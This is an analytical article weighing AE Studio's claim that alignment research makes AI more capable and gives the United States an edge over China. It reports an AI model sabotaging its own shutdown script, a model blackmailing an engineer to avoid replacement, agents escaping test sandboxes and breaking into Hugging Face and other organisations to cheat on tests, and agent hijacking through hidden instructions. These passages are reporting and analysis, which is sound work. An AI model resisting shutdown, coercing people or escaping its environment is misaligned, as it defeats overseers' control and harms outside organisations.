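# AE Studio's case that alignment research is a national competitive advantage

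## What does AE Studio argue?

AE Studio is an American software consultancy that builds AI products for clients and researches AI safety. Its chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, has argued since 2024 that research into making AI do what people intend also makes AI more capable, so the country that funds it will lead in AI. He wants that country to be the United States, with the federal government paying for the research. The consulting business pays for part of the company's research, and AE Studio describes its research team as grant-funded too. The company could gain from the policy it recommends. Three government procurement marketplaces, one of them run by the Pentagon's AI office, have rated its work "awardable", meaning it qualifies for a contract.

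### Alignment, RLHF and the alignment tax

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend, and alignment research studies how to do that. Capabilities are what a system is able to do, whatever it is used for. A capable system can still be misaligned. For example, an AI agent told to make a faulty program pass its tests might delete the tests instead of fixing the program, which it may well have had the skill to do.

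A chatbot starts out as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. A base model can contain a great deal of knowledge and still be awkward to use, because it treats a question as text to continue. It may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers and mark the better ones, a second model learns to predict these preferences, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT in 2022. Rosenblatt (2025), in *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, compared AI before RLHF to a genius who ignores requests and might write a ransom note when asked for a recipe.

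The alignment tax is the extra cost, or lost performance, of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one. For example, a developer might have to spend a tenth more on computing to make a model trustworthy, or the trustworthy model might solve fewer problems. AE Studio uses "negative alignment tax" for the case where a technique that aligns a system also makes it more capable. Most of Rosenblatt's public case depends on the claim that such techniques exist and that researchers can find more of them.

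### From a researchers' forum to the Wall Street Journal

AE Studio first made the argument as advice to other alignment researchers, in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, posted in September 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where many of them discuss their work. The company had just surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing alignment and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive goals.

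AE Studio assumed that investors and companies will keep pushing towards more powerful AI, whatever safety researchers would prefer. It argued that an alignment technique that reduces performance will therefore lose out, and that companies indifferent to safety will have no reason to adopt one that leaves performance unchanged. But a technique that improves performance will spread even among those companies. RLHF was the main example. In the best imaginable case, a technique would remove the risk of human extinction and be so useful that anyone building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across all cognitive work) would have to adopt it.

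The post is much more guarded than the op-eds that followed. AE Studio called the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic", wrote that RLHF "probably won't scale", and said that safetywashing (presenting capabilities work as progress on safety) was a real concern.

Some readers of the September 2024 post questioned how it defined the alignment tax. One gave the example of an AI agent that works through the consequences of an action before taking it, which can help it check whether the action will succeed or whether it is ethical. Adding the ethical check always takes a little longer, so on this view using the technique for alignment still carries a small tax. AE Studio replied that some techniques, especially RLHF, improve capability as part of how they work. Another reader distinguished two meanings of the alignment tax: how much harder it is to build a safe form of very powerful AI than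 a dangerous one, and how much alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI on average. Alignment work can make AI more useful on average even if safe AI remains harder to build. AE Studio accepted this distinction, which matters for its later arguments because the case for national competitiveness depends only on the gain in usefulness, while a case for safety would require making safe AI no harder to build than dangerous AI.

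In November 2024, ten days after Donald Trump won the presidential election, AE Studio published *Making a conservative case for alignment*, an account of the arguments it had been taking to Republican lawmakers. The company argued that an AGI outside anyone's control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one, so the United States had to lead on both capabilities and safety. It reported that lawmakers were receptive to a public and private effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It also bet that the incoming government would not tolerate a large alignment tax, so its political strategy depended heavily on the tax being negative. In a footnote about the conflict of interest, AE Studio said it had at first been reluctant to promote its own research in Washington, and then took advice to be more direct about it.

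A congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project to win the AI race, and Rosenblatt argued in *How Trump can make AI safe* that alignment should be part of it. The Las Vegas Review-Journal ran the op-ed, which he wrote for the syndicate InsideSources. It refers to Joe Biden as a former president and to Trump's return to office as a fresh opportunity, which places it in early 2025. The tone towards China was milder than it later became, and he urged Trump to use his deal-making skills and to avoid pushing Beijing into seeing AI as a zero-sum race.

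An essay published in two versions in February 2025 listed ten papers as evidence that alignment techniques improve performance. On 1 June 2025, the Wall Street Journal published Rosenblatt's *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, which showed little of the caution of September 2024. Rosenblatt opened with tests in which AI models sabotaged a shutdown command or blackmailed an engineer, then turned to what he called the upside: the research that keeps AI under control "also unlocks its commercial power". He credited RLHF with adding trillions of dollars to the value of AI and said that China had understood the point. He wrote that the nation that learns to maintain alignment will have AI that fights for its interests.

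The fullest policy statement appeared in the Journal in December 2025. *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* (Rosenblatt and Berg, 2025) shifted the argument's emphasis to defence. (Cameron Berg was a research director at AE Studio.) Rosenblatt and Berg wrote that the Pentagon was negotiating contracts worth up to $200 million each with AI labs, without any comparable investment in making the systems steerable and secure. They also widened the definition of alignment to mean that a system's objectives and reasoning stay stable and faithful to the mission in new situations, over long periods and under attack, which is much more demanding than requiring a chatbot to follow instructions.

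A third Journal op-ed on the theme, "How to Beat China and Make AI Safe", followed in July 2026. It argues that winning the AI race and making AI safe "are the same problem", according to AE Studio's *Media & writing* page. The company's newsletter from that summer, *GRAM momentum edition*, says Rosenblatt proposed that America build the world's most capable open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, and remove its dangerous capabilities before release. Chinese models, which their makers give away, would then be second-best.

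The technique behind that proposal is Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), which AE Studio developed with the AI company Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a small group of extra neurons to every layer of a language model for each sensitive subject, such as virology. When the model trains on virology texts, the training changes the virology neurons more often than the rest of the network, so most of the specialised knowledge collects there. Deleting those neurons removes it. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, deletion worked about as well as never training on the virology texts. In a separate test on a model of 800 million parameters, the knowledge stayed largely removed when the researchers acted as attackers and tried to train it back in.

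Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited GRAM that July as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, according to an AE Studio press release (2026). But GRAM supports the original thesis less well than the op-ed's title suggests. Roland and colleagues found that its performance on general text was close to an ordinary model's but no better, which is evidence of a very small alignment tax. They also call the work preliminary and have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions.

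### The premises and the requests

Put together, the texts make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Alignment research makes AI more capable and more valuable commercially.
2. Armed forces cannot rely on AI that may disobey orders, carry hidden flaws or drift from its mission.
3. Private labs optimise for commercial performance and leave important alignment problems unfunded.
4. China is already investing in AI that it can control.
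5. Therefore Washington should fund alignment research, and doing so will help the United States to lead in AI.

The military premise does not depend on the claim about capability. An army that cannot trust a system to shut down on command has reason to pay for a fix, even if the fix makes the system slower. The army would need that fix even without competition from China, which makes the need more urgent.

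The claims about commerce are harder to reconcile. In June 2025, Rosenblatt wrote in the Journal that alignment unlocks commercial power. Six months later, Rosenblatt and Berg wrote there that the security problems labs neglect "lack commercial importance", so the government has to step in. If alignment is so profitable, it is unclear why companies would neglect it.

Both statements can be true if they concern different research. Teaching a chatbot to follow instructions sells subscriptions, but proving that nobody can circumvent a shutdown procedure may not. In that case, we can infer little from the commercial success of RLHF about the work that taxpayers would fund. In the February 2025 essay *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, Rosenblatt (2025) hints at a better reconciliation, arguing that the entire field benefits from shared insights when more organisations contribute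 to alignment research. If the gains are large but spread across every competitor, no single lab has much reason to pay for them, but a government might. Neither op-ed develops this argument, although it is the standard economic case for public research and would make the premises consistent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, later known for the essay series *Situational Awareness*, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning in his March 2023 post *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment*. He argued that because society cares about safety, a developer's ability to align its AGI could determine whether the developer gets to deploy it. His argument doesn't require a negative alignment tax, because alignment would win the race by making deployment possible, even if the aligned system were no more capable than its rivals.

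What AE Studio wants from Washington has settled into three requests, which Rosenblatt and Berg list in the December 2025 op-ed:

- **Direct federal funding of neglected approaches**, AE Studio's name for alignment ideas that get little funding or attention. The precedents they cite are cryptography and semiconductor security, where the market's incentives did not match the needs of defence.
- **Alignment work as a condition of major Pentagon AI contracts.** Contractors would have to devote computing resources to interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), to verified shutdown procedures, to keeping a system's long-term objectives stable and to removing "sleeper agents", hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.
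- **Alignment requirements for AI research zones on federal land**, from the start of construction.

AE Studio argues for funding many neglected ideas at once because nobody knows which will work. In February 2025 Rosenblatt compared this approach to that of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose programmes place large bets expecting most to fail. AE Studio does not specify a budget or a share of computing.

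The requests have also become firmer. The February essay asked the government to reward companies that adopt good alignment methods, through grants, computing credits or preference in contracting, "without penalizing nonadoption". It also proposed that computing centres on federal land reserve a percentage of their capacity for "capability-friendly" alignment research, and that AI agents do alignment research, which it argued would be worth the money even if only about 1% of their output proved useful. By December, the request was for the Pentagon to require alignment work from its contractors, and the listed problems were ones the writers thought the market would ignore.

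### Solar panels and the F-16

The two versions of the February 2025 essay share most of their text. AE Studio posted *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* on LessWrong on 22 February, with solar power as its central comparison. The version Rosenblatt published on the company's site three days later uses the F-16 fighter instead. The LessWrong version refers to right-leaning policymakers as "them" when it recommends treating them as equal partners, while the later version says "us conservatives". The later version also replaces the reference to feed-in tariffs for solar power with one to procurement incentives for cybersecurity.

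Tailoring a pitch to its audience is ordinary advocacy, but the F-16 version makes a more serious change by omitting a footnote. In that footnote, which appears in the solar version, AE Studio concedes that methods like those in its ten papers are "highly unlikely to be sufficient for aligning superintelligent systems", and that more capable models may be better at getting around human oversight. A lawmaker deciding whether to fund this research as protection against dangerous AI would need this information more than the forum's readers did.

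The two comparisons also support different claims. According to the essay, the price of solar power fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 after decades of research, public support and growing scale. If alignment followed the same pattern, any loss in performance would start large and shrink, which would justify subsidies even if alignment reduces performance today. The comparison is weak because electricity buyers can see the price per kilowatt-hour and choose the cheaper source, but nobody has a comparable measure of alignment, so the market cannot reward it as easily.

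The F-16 is supposed to show something stronger. According to Rosenblatt and Berg, no other fighter has been as successful, and the F-16 owed its success to the tight constraints on its design. The constraints came from the "Fighter Mafia", a group of officers and analysts around the Air Force colonel John Boyd, who thought American fighters had grown too heavy. Boyd's energy-manoeuvrability theory compares aircraft by how fast they can gain height or speed at a given moment:

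specific excess power = (thrust − drag) × speed ÷ weight

All else being equal, a lighter aircraft has more power to spare in a dogfight. So in 1972 the Air Force's lightweight fighter programme asked for an aircraft of about 20,000 pounds for daytime air combat, and the F-16 prototype flew in 1974.

The Air Force then relaxed the constraints because it wanted an aircraft that could also attack ground targets. The production F-16 had a larger wing, a longer fuselage, more attachment points for weapons and a bigger nose to hold a radar, and it weighed about a quarter more than the prototype. Boyd's circle had wanted a simple dogfighter, but later versions carried radar-guided missiles for targets beyond the pilot's sight. The original constraints made the aircraft agile and kept its price down, but air forces around the world bought a multirole aircraft, and much of that versatility came from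 the additions.

A deeper problem with the analogy is that weight is a term in the formula, so limiting it was a performance requirement from the beginning. The Fighter Mafia and its opponents disagreed about how to win air battles, and neither side proposed giving up performance for safety. A closer parallel to alignment would be a rule that designers accepted to protect pilots, but that also turned out to make the aircraft better in combat.

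Even if the F-16 were a perfect parallel, it would show only that a constraint can do more good than harm. Other constraints in aviation have done more harm. In the 1960s the Pentagon insisted that the Air Force and the Navy share one basic design, the F-111; the Navy's version came out too heavy, and the government cancelled it in 1968. Only experiments on AI models can settle how often alignment techniques turn out like the F-16 rather than the F-111.

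## Does alignment research make AI more capable?

AE Studio's best evidence comes from RLHF, particularly InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI's alignment team trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to customers' prompts and to prompts of their own, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model that predicts people's preferences. Finally, OpenAI adjusted GPT-3 towards answers that the reward model scored highly, using about 31,000 prompts and no further grading by people.

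The contractors then compared answers from the two models and preferred InstructGPT's answer to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples of how to follow instructions, the figure fell to 71%, so part of the gain came from drawing out abilities that GPT-3 already had. On tasks that required using only the information in a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

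On standard benchmarks, though, RLHF made GPT-3 worse. Its score on SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, fell from 64 out of 100 to 44. Its score on DROP, which requires simple reasoning about the numbers in a passage, fell from 28 to 13, and its score for translating French into English fell from 39 to 24. OpenAI reversed some of these losses by mixing GPT-3's original training text back in during the last step. That raised the three scores to 60, 15 and 34, and the resulting model beat GPT-3 on one other benchmark. Like AE Studio, Ouyang and colleagues wanted to eliminate the alignment tax because it gives people an incentive to use unaligned models.

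OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* reports that some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the original model, a drawback OpenAI had not noticed from benchmark results.

InstructGPT's training rewarded helpfulness more than safety. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT gave advice, including bribing an employee. Following instructions is part of alignment, and RLHF clearly made the model better at it, but also more useful to someone who wants to steal.

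Anthropic ran a similar experiment the same year and also collected ratings for harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that whether the training helped or hurt performance depended on the size of the model. Small models got much worse on a range of language tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than their base models without examples in the prompt, and equally well with them. The training also made models already specialised in code better at programming.

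An earlier paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), found much the same pattern without RLHF, using only a prompt that described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt made small models worse and the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models better, although models of every size did slightly worse on one language test. Leading models now have far more than 13 billion parameters, so this pattern supports AE Studio's case.

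### Where the 70% may come from

In his June 2025 op-ed, Rosenblatt wrote that aligned AI beats unaligned AI at practical tasks "more than 70% of the time", crediting the finding to unnamed researchers. InstructGPT is a possible source, since its preference rates of 71% and 85% both fit the description, but the op-ed does not confirm this.

If InstructGPT is the source, the sentence goes beyond what OpenAI measured. The prompts came mostly from real customers, but more than half were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and the contractors judged which answer they liked better, not whether a customer could get a job done with it. A preference rate also doesn't measure the size of the improvement, because a model whose answers were always slightly better would win every time. The 71% has a margin of error of four points either way, so the true rate could be below 70%.

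### Aligned compared with what?

Both 2022 studies compared an aligned model with a base model, and this choice can decide whether the alignment tax comes out positive or negative. We can write the tax as a share of the baseline's score:

alignment tax = (baseline score − aligned score) ÷ baseline score

In an invented example, a base model scores 50 on some test of ability. A copy trained only to be helpful scores 80, and another trained to be helpful and harmless scores 78. Measured against the base model, the tax on the second copy is (50 − 78) ÷ 50, or −56%, a large gain. Measured against the copy trained only to be helpful, it is (80 − 78) ÷ 80, or 2.5%, a small loss.

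A company deciding whether to do any such training needs the first comparison, but nobody now sells a raw base model as a chatbot. A company deciding whether to add harmlessness training needs the second comparison, and so does a government deciding whether to fund research that the market neglects. Bai and colleagues found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained only on ratings of helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which answers people considered harmless, and the reverse was also true. Larger reward models were better at handling both goals at once.

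Readers of AE Studio's September 2024 post raised this objection without doing the arithmetic. One pointed out that turning GPT-4's base model into GPT-4 trains it to be both useful and safe, so comparing the two models mixes the two effects. Another thought capabilities would probably improve if developers rewarded models only for being helpful, not for being harmless. AE Studio conceded that it may be too simple to say a whole technique has a negative alignment tax, since a slight change in how a developer applies it could produce a misaligned model. It still thought researchers would very likely find techniques that improve both alignment and capabilities.

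A third reader objected that if a lab knows a cheaper way to improve capabilities, the money it spends on alignment is still a tax, even when the alignment work improves capabilities too. AE Studio answered that alignment might sometimes be the cheapest way. InstructGPT offers some support for this, at least for pleasing users in 2022. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

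### The ten papers

Going by the February 2025 essay's own summaries, the ten papers on its list measured quite different things:

- Two tested a safety property. *Aligner* trains a small model to correct a larger model's answers, which made them more helpful, harmless and honest. *Multi-Objective RLHF* trains a set of models to balance helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.
- Six tested reasoning, accuracy or the quality of criticism. *Step-KTO* and *Critique Fine-Tuning* improved mathematics, *Zero-Shot Verification-Guided Chain of Thought* improved mathematics and common-sense questions, *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* improved planning, *RAG-Reward* made answers based on retrieved documents more accurate, and *Shepherd* produced better critiques of other models' answers.
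- One, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* by Lin and colleagues (2023), reduced a tax that it had first measured.
- The last, *Feature Guided Activation Additions*, steers a model by changing its internal activity as it runs. It is a method of control, and the essay reports more precise steering.

The middle group is the problem. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* has a model generate many candidate plans, combine them and refine the results, which Rosenblatt describes as aligning the inference process. If any method that makes a model right more often counts as alignment, then alignment improves capabilities by definition, and the claim no longer supports funding one kind of research over another. *Step-KTO* has a better case for inclusion because it gives the model feedback on every step of a solution as well as on the final answer, which may make the reasoning easier for a person to check.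 Even so, the improvement the essay reports is in mathematics.

Lin and colleagues' paper is the most informative of the ten, because it measured what alignment cost. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. They then compared several remedies, and the best was model merging, which averages the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from before and after RLHF:

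merged weight = α × weight after RLHF + (1 − α) × weight before RLHF

For example, if a weight was 0.2 before RLHF and 0.6 after it, setting α to 0.5 gives 0.4. Moving α towards 1 keeps more of the alignment but less of the original skills. This simple averaging gave a better trade-off than more complicated methods. That is useful to developers, but it is an odd example of alignment as a competitive advantage, because a slight loss of skills remained and there was no gain.

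### Reasoning models

Newer measurements cover reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from an ordinary chat model. They trained it to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. SafeChain contains long chains of thought, while DirectRefusal, their own dataset, contains a short fixed thought followed by a refusal. They then tested the models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and 1,000 harmful questions. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above to the models' average scores.

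| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers | Tax against reasoning model | Tax against chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8 | 16.7% | – | – |
| Reasoning model | 63.4 | 60.4% | – | – |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% | 11% | −38% |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% | 49% | 20% |

The SafeChain row is a real example of the baseline problem. The finished model scored 38% better than the chat model, but the improvement came entirely from the reasoning training, and the safety training reduced it. The finished model also gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the chat model.

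The drop in capability varied a lot between models. When Huang and colleagues applied SafeChain to a DeepSeek reasoning model, the model's science test score fell by only one point, but its harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. Another model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer.

Huang and colleagues used a fairly crude method, and all three of their reasoning models came from the same chat model, so the size of the tax may differ in commercial systems. Jiang and colleagues, who created SafeChain, had reported that it improved reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce the improvement.

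Researchers have since tried to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several attempts, such as using safety examples with shorter chains of thought, or freezing the parts of the network that matter most for reasoning during safety training. A more recent method, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), first teaches the model to reason about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and then uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It counts any fall below the model's score before safety training as a tax, the stricter of the two baselines. This work mostly aims to avoid losing capability, and there would be little need for it if safety training usually made reasoning models smarter.

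### AE Studio's own experiments

AE Studio has tested how one of its neglected approaches, self-other overlap, affects both deception and general ability. The idea comes from research on empathy, which suggests that people's brains represent others partly in the same way as themselves. A model that treats a person's situation like its own might be less likely to deceive them.

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, gave models pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, the model itself plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans the theft and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. Training then reduced the difference between the model's internal activity (A) on the two prompts:

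overlap loss = average of (A on the "self" prompt − A on the "Bob" prompt)²

To test for deception, the researchers told the model that it wanted to steal an expensive object. In the scenario, Bob also wanted the object and asked the model which room it was in. Sending Bob to the room with the cheap object counted as deceptive. They measured general ability with MT-Bench, which scores a chatbot's answers out of 10.

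| Model | Deceptive answers before | after | MT-Bench before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.3% | 7.26 | 7.30 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 | 8.40 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 | 8.50 |

Telling the models to be honest had almost no effect, so the drop in deception is impressive. But the models did not clearly become more capable. Mistral's improvement of 0.04 is smaller than the variation between training runs, and the two larger models' scores fell by about 5%. The largest also became slightly worse at keeping track of what Bob believed when his view of the facts differed from its own. Many developers would probably accept this small alignment tax for a model that deceived people less.

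The technique did not always carry over to new situations, either. In a treasure hunt where the model could mislead a rival, Mistral still deceived the rival more than 99% of the time after the training, although the two larger models stopped completely. Mike Vaiana, one of the researchers, responded to criticism by calling the work early and pointing out that the team had never claimed it was better than other methods.

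GRAM, the method for confining dangerous knowledge to removable modules, gives a similar result in different units. Roland and colleagues measure performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same score. In their test on children's stories, GRAM reached 0.94 on general material, equivalent to losing about 6% of the training compute. When they split the removable material among up to 20 modules, the ratio was around 0.88. On realistic data, a larger GRAM model came closer to the ordinary one.

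All these taxes could be larger than they look, because a test finds losses only in the abilities it covers. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which describes alignment methods that its model Claude developed. The company rejected a method only if it damaged one of a limited set of abilities chosen in advance, so the methods it accepted may have damaged others. OpenAI's customers had noticed a loss of this kind in InstructGPT.

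Comparisons between commercial models are weak evidence of whether alignment work makes a model more capable, because the models also differ in size, training data and much else, and their makers keep most of the details secret. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of the same large model, leave one alignment technique out of the second, and publish both sets of scores.

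## Would better alignment give the United States an advantage over China?

Better alignment could help a country in two ways. Its armed forces and power companies could use AI for work that a rival would not trust AI to do. Or its labs could find a technique that makes AI more capable, as RLHF did, and stay ahead until others copied it. Trustworthy AI is worth having even if it performs somewhat worse, but a new technique gives an advantage only if it improves AI and rivals cannot quickly copy it.

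### AI that an army can trust

Others made the argument about trust before Rosenblatt made it in the Wall Street Journal. *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) compared misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on its launch pad. An army might tell such a system to hack the enemy's servers, and the system might hack the army's own servers instead. If so, it would not matter if China built powerful misaligned AI first, because the AI would make China weaker.

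In June 2025, Rosenblatt cited two tests as evidence that AI is not yet trustworthy. In one, the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model basic maths problems and warned it after the third that the machine would shut down when o3 asked for the next one. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 edited the shutdown script so that it no longer worked. Those runs included no instruction to allow the shutdown. When Palisade repeated the test with an explicit instruction to allow it, o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, according to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*. Two other OpenAI models did so in 12 runs and one run, while models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time.

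Rosenblatt opened his op-ed by claiming that o3 "rewrote its own code", but in the next paragraph he accurately described it as editing a script. The script was a file on the computer where o3 was working, and editing it did not change the model. AI agents routinely edit files, and a model rewriting its own code would be a much bigger event.

Rosenblatt thought o3 had concluded that staying on would help it achieve its other goals. A simpler explanation is that o3 had problems to finish and a warning that it would be shut down, and nobody had told it whether finishing or allowing the shutdown mattered more. The drop from 79 runs to 7 fits this explanation. But it doesn't account for the 7 runs in which o3 disobeyed a clear instruction, and a 7% failure rate would be unacceptable in a weapon whatever the cause.

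In the other test, Anthropic told its Claude Opus 4 model that another AI would replace it, and gave it invented emails suggesting that the lead engineer was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would try blackmail in ordinary use.

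The incidents of summer 2026 are stronger evidence because AI agents entered the systems of real organisations. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with some safeguards loosened. An agent running on these models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's hidden answers. It obtained several credentials and some internal datasets.

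Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that experts disagreed about whether the agent had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, thought it had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" fitted if it meant going far beyond what OpenAI intended, without malice. Both accounts describe a misaligned agent, since OpenAI did not intend it to cheat.

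Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could fine them up to 3% of yearly sales. China has the same problem. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an American security firm's finding that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model also broke out of a cybersecurity test environment.

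These incidents support the argument about trust, but they count against the idea that whoever solves alignment will have the most capable AI. OpenAI had not solved the problem of controlling the agent it built, but the agent was still skilled enough to break into another company.

### How secure are Chinese models?

The best public comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI. In September 2025 it published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In these attacks, which NIST calls agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in material the agent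 will read, such as an email. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords.

CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. Using it, CAISI got DeepSeek's model to answer 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI is not neutral, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary announced the results by saying "American AI dominates". The models are also old now. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and suggests that the United States already had an advantage in trustworthy AI when Rosenblatt and Berg were warning that the country treated alignment as an afterthought.

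DeepSeek's models spread despite the advantage. CAISI noted that their downloads had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Many developers evidently care about other things more than resistance to hijacking, so an advantage in trust may matter most to buyers who cannot tolerate a failure, such as armed forces.

Even there, the advantage depends on how much they delegate to AI. Rosenblatt and Berg were thinking of systems that run on their own for long periods. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in late 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. If both countries keep to the agreement, trustworthy AI will still be useful for logistics or cyber defence, but less so for the decisions that matter most in a war.

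### Can American labs keep a new technique to themselves?

RLHF soon spread to China. OpenAI published its description of InstructGPT in March 2022, and a year later the Chinese company Baidu launched Ernie Bot, a chatbot it said was built partly with RLHF. In his June 2025 op-ed, Rosenblatt also praised direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Researchers at Stanford published it in May 2023, and DeepSeek described using it in January 2024. A month later DeepSeek published its own reinforcement learning method, which researchers outside China then adopted. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that most advances in one country soon reach the other through publication or theft.

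CAISI has measured how far behind China is overall. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the centre put China's best model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own choice of tests had suggested about two. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800:

ratio of the odds = 3^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

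GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. The eight-month gap is large, but it reflects chips, data and everything else that goes into a model, so one alignment technique would probably produce a smaller lead.

The best reply to this argument is that, besides a published method, a lab needs good data, engineers who have used the method before, and the many details that companies leave out of their papers. CAISI's security tests support this reply. DeepSeek's models refused harmful requests far less reliably than American ones, even though researchers had published the basic methods for training models to refuse years earlier. DeepSeek may have lacked the skill, or it may not have made refusals a priority, in which case it could close the gap as soon as it decides to.

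A short lead might also be enough to give the United States an advantage. Rosenblatt and Berg argue that the chance to build in security will pass once AI models can design their successors. If that speeds up AI progress, a lead of a few months could grow much larger, as long as the American lab keeps control of what it builds.

AE Studio does little to keep its techniques in the United States. It has published its work on self-other overlap and on GRAM, and in July 2026 Rosenblatt proposed an open-weight model, which Chinese labs could also download. This openness makes sense if the aim is to spread safer methods or to make American models the standard that others build on, but less sense if the aim is to know something that China doesn't. Secrecy would be hard to maintain anyway, since Rosenblatt and Berg themselves wrote that Chinese intelligence had penetrated leading AI labs.

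### How much would a technique or a safety rule change?

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, made a narrower claim than Rosenblatt's. He mainly argued that the safety laws then under discussion would cost too little to make America lose the race. He added that safety rules might even speed America up relative to China, for example by protecting data centres from Chinese spies or by tracking chips to stop smuggling. None of this requires alignment to make AI more capable. California's and New York's bills mostly asked large AI companies to publish their safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. He estimated that testing would cost about $25 million, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a model such as GPT-6, which he put at $25 billion or more. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1%. He allowed another 1% for future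 demands, such as outside audits.

Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. If training costs 2% more, that lead shrinks to about 9.8 times (10 ÷ 1.02). Exports of advanced chips affect the lead far more. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed the chip sales then under discussion.

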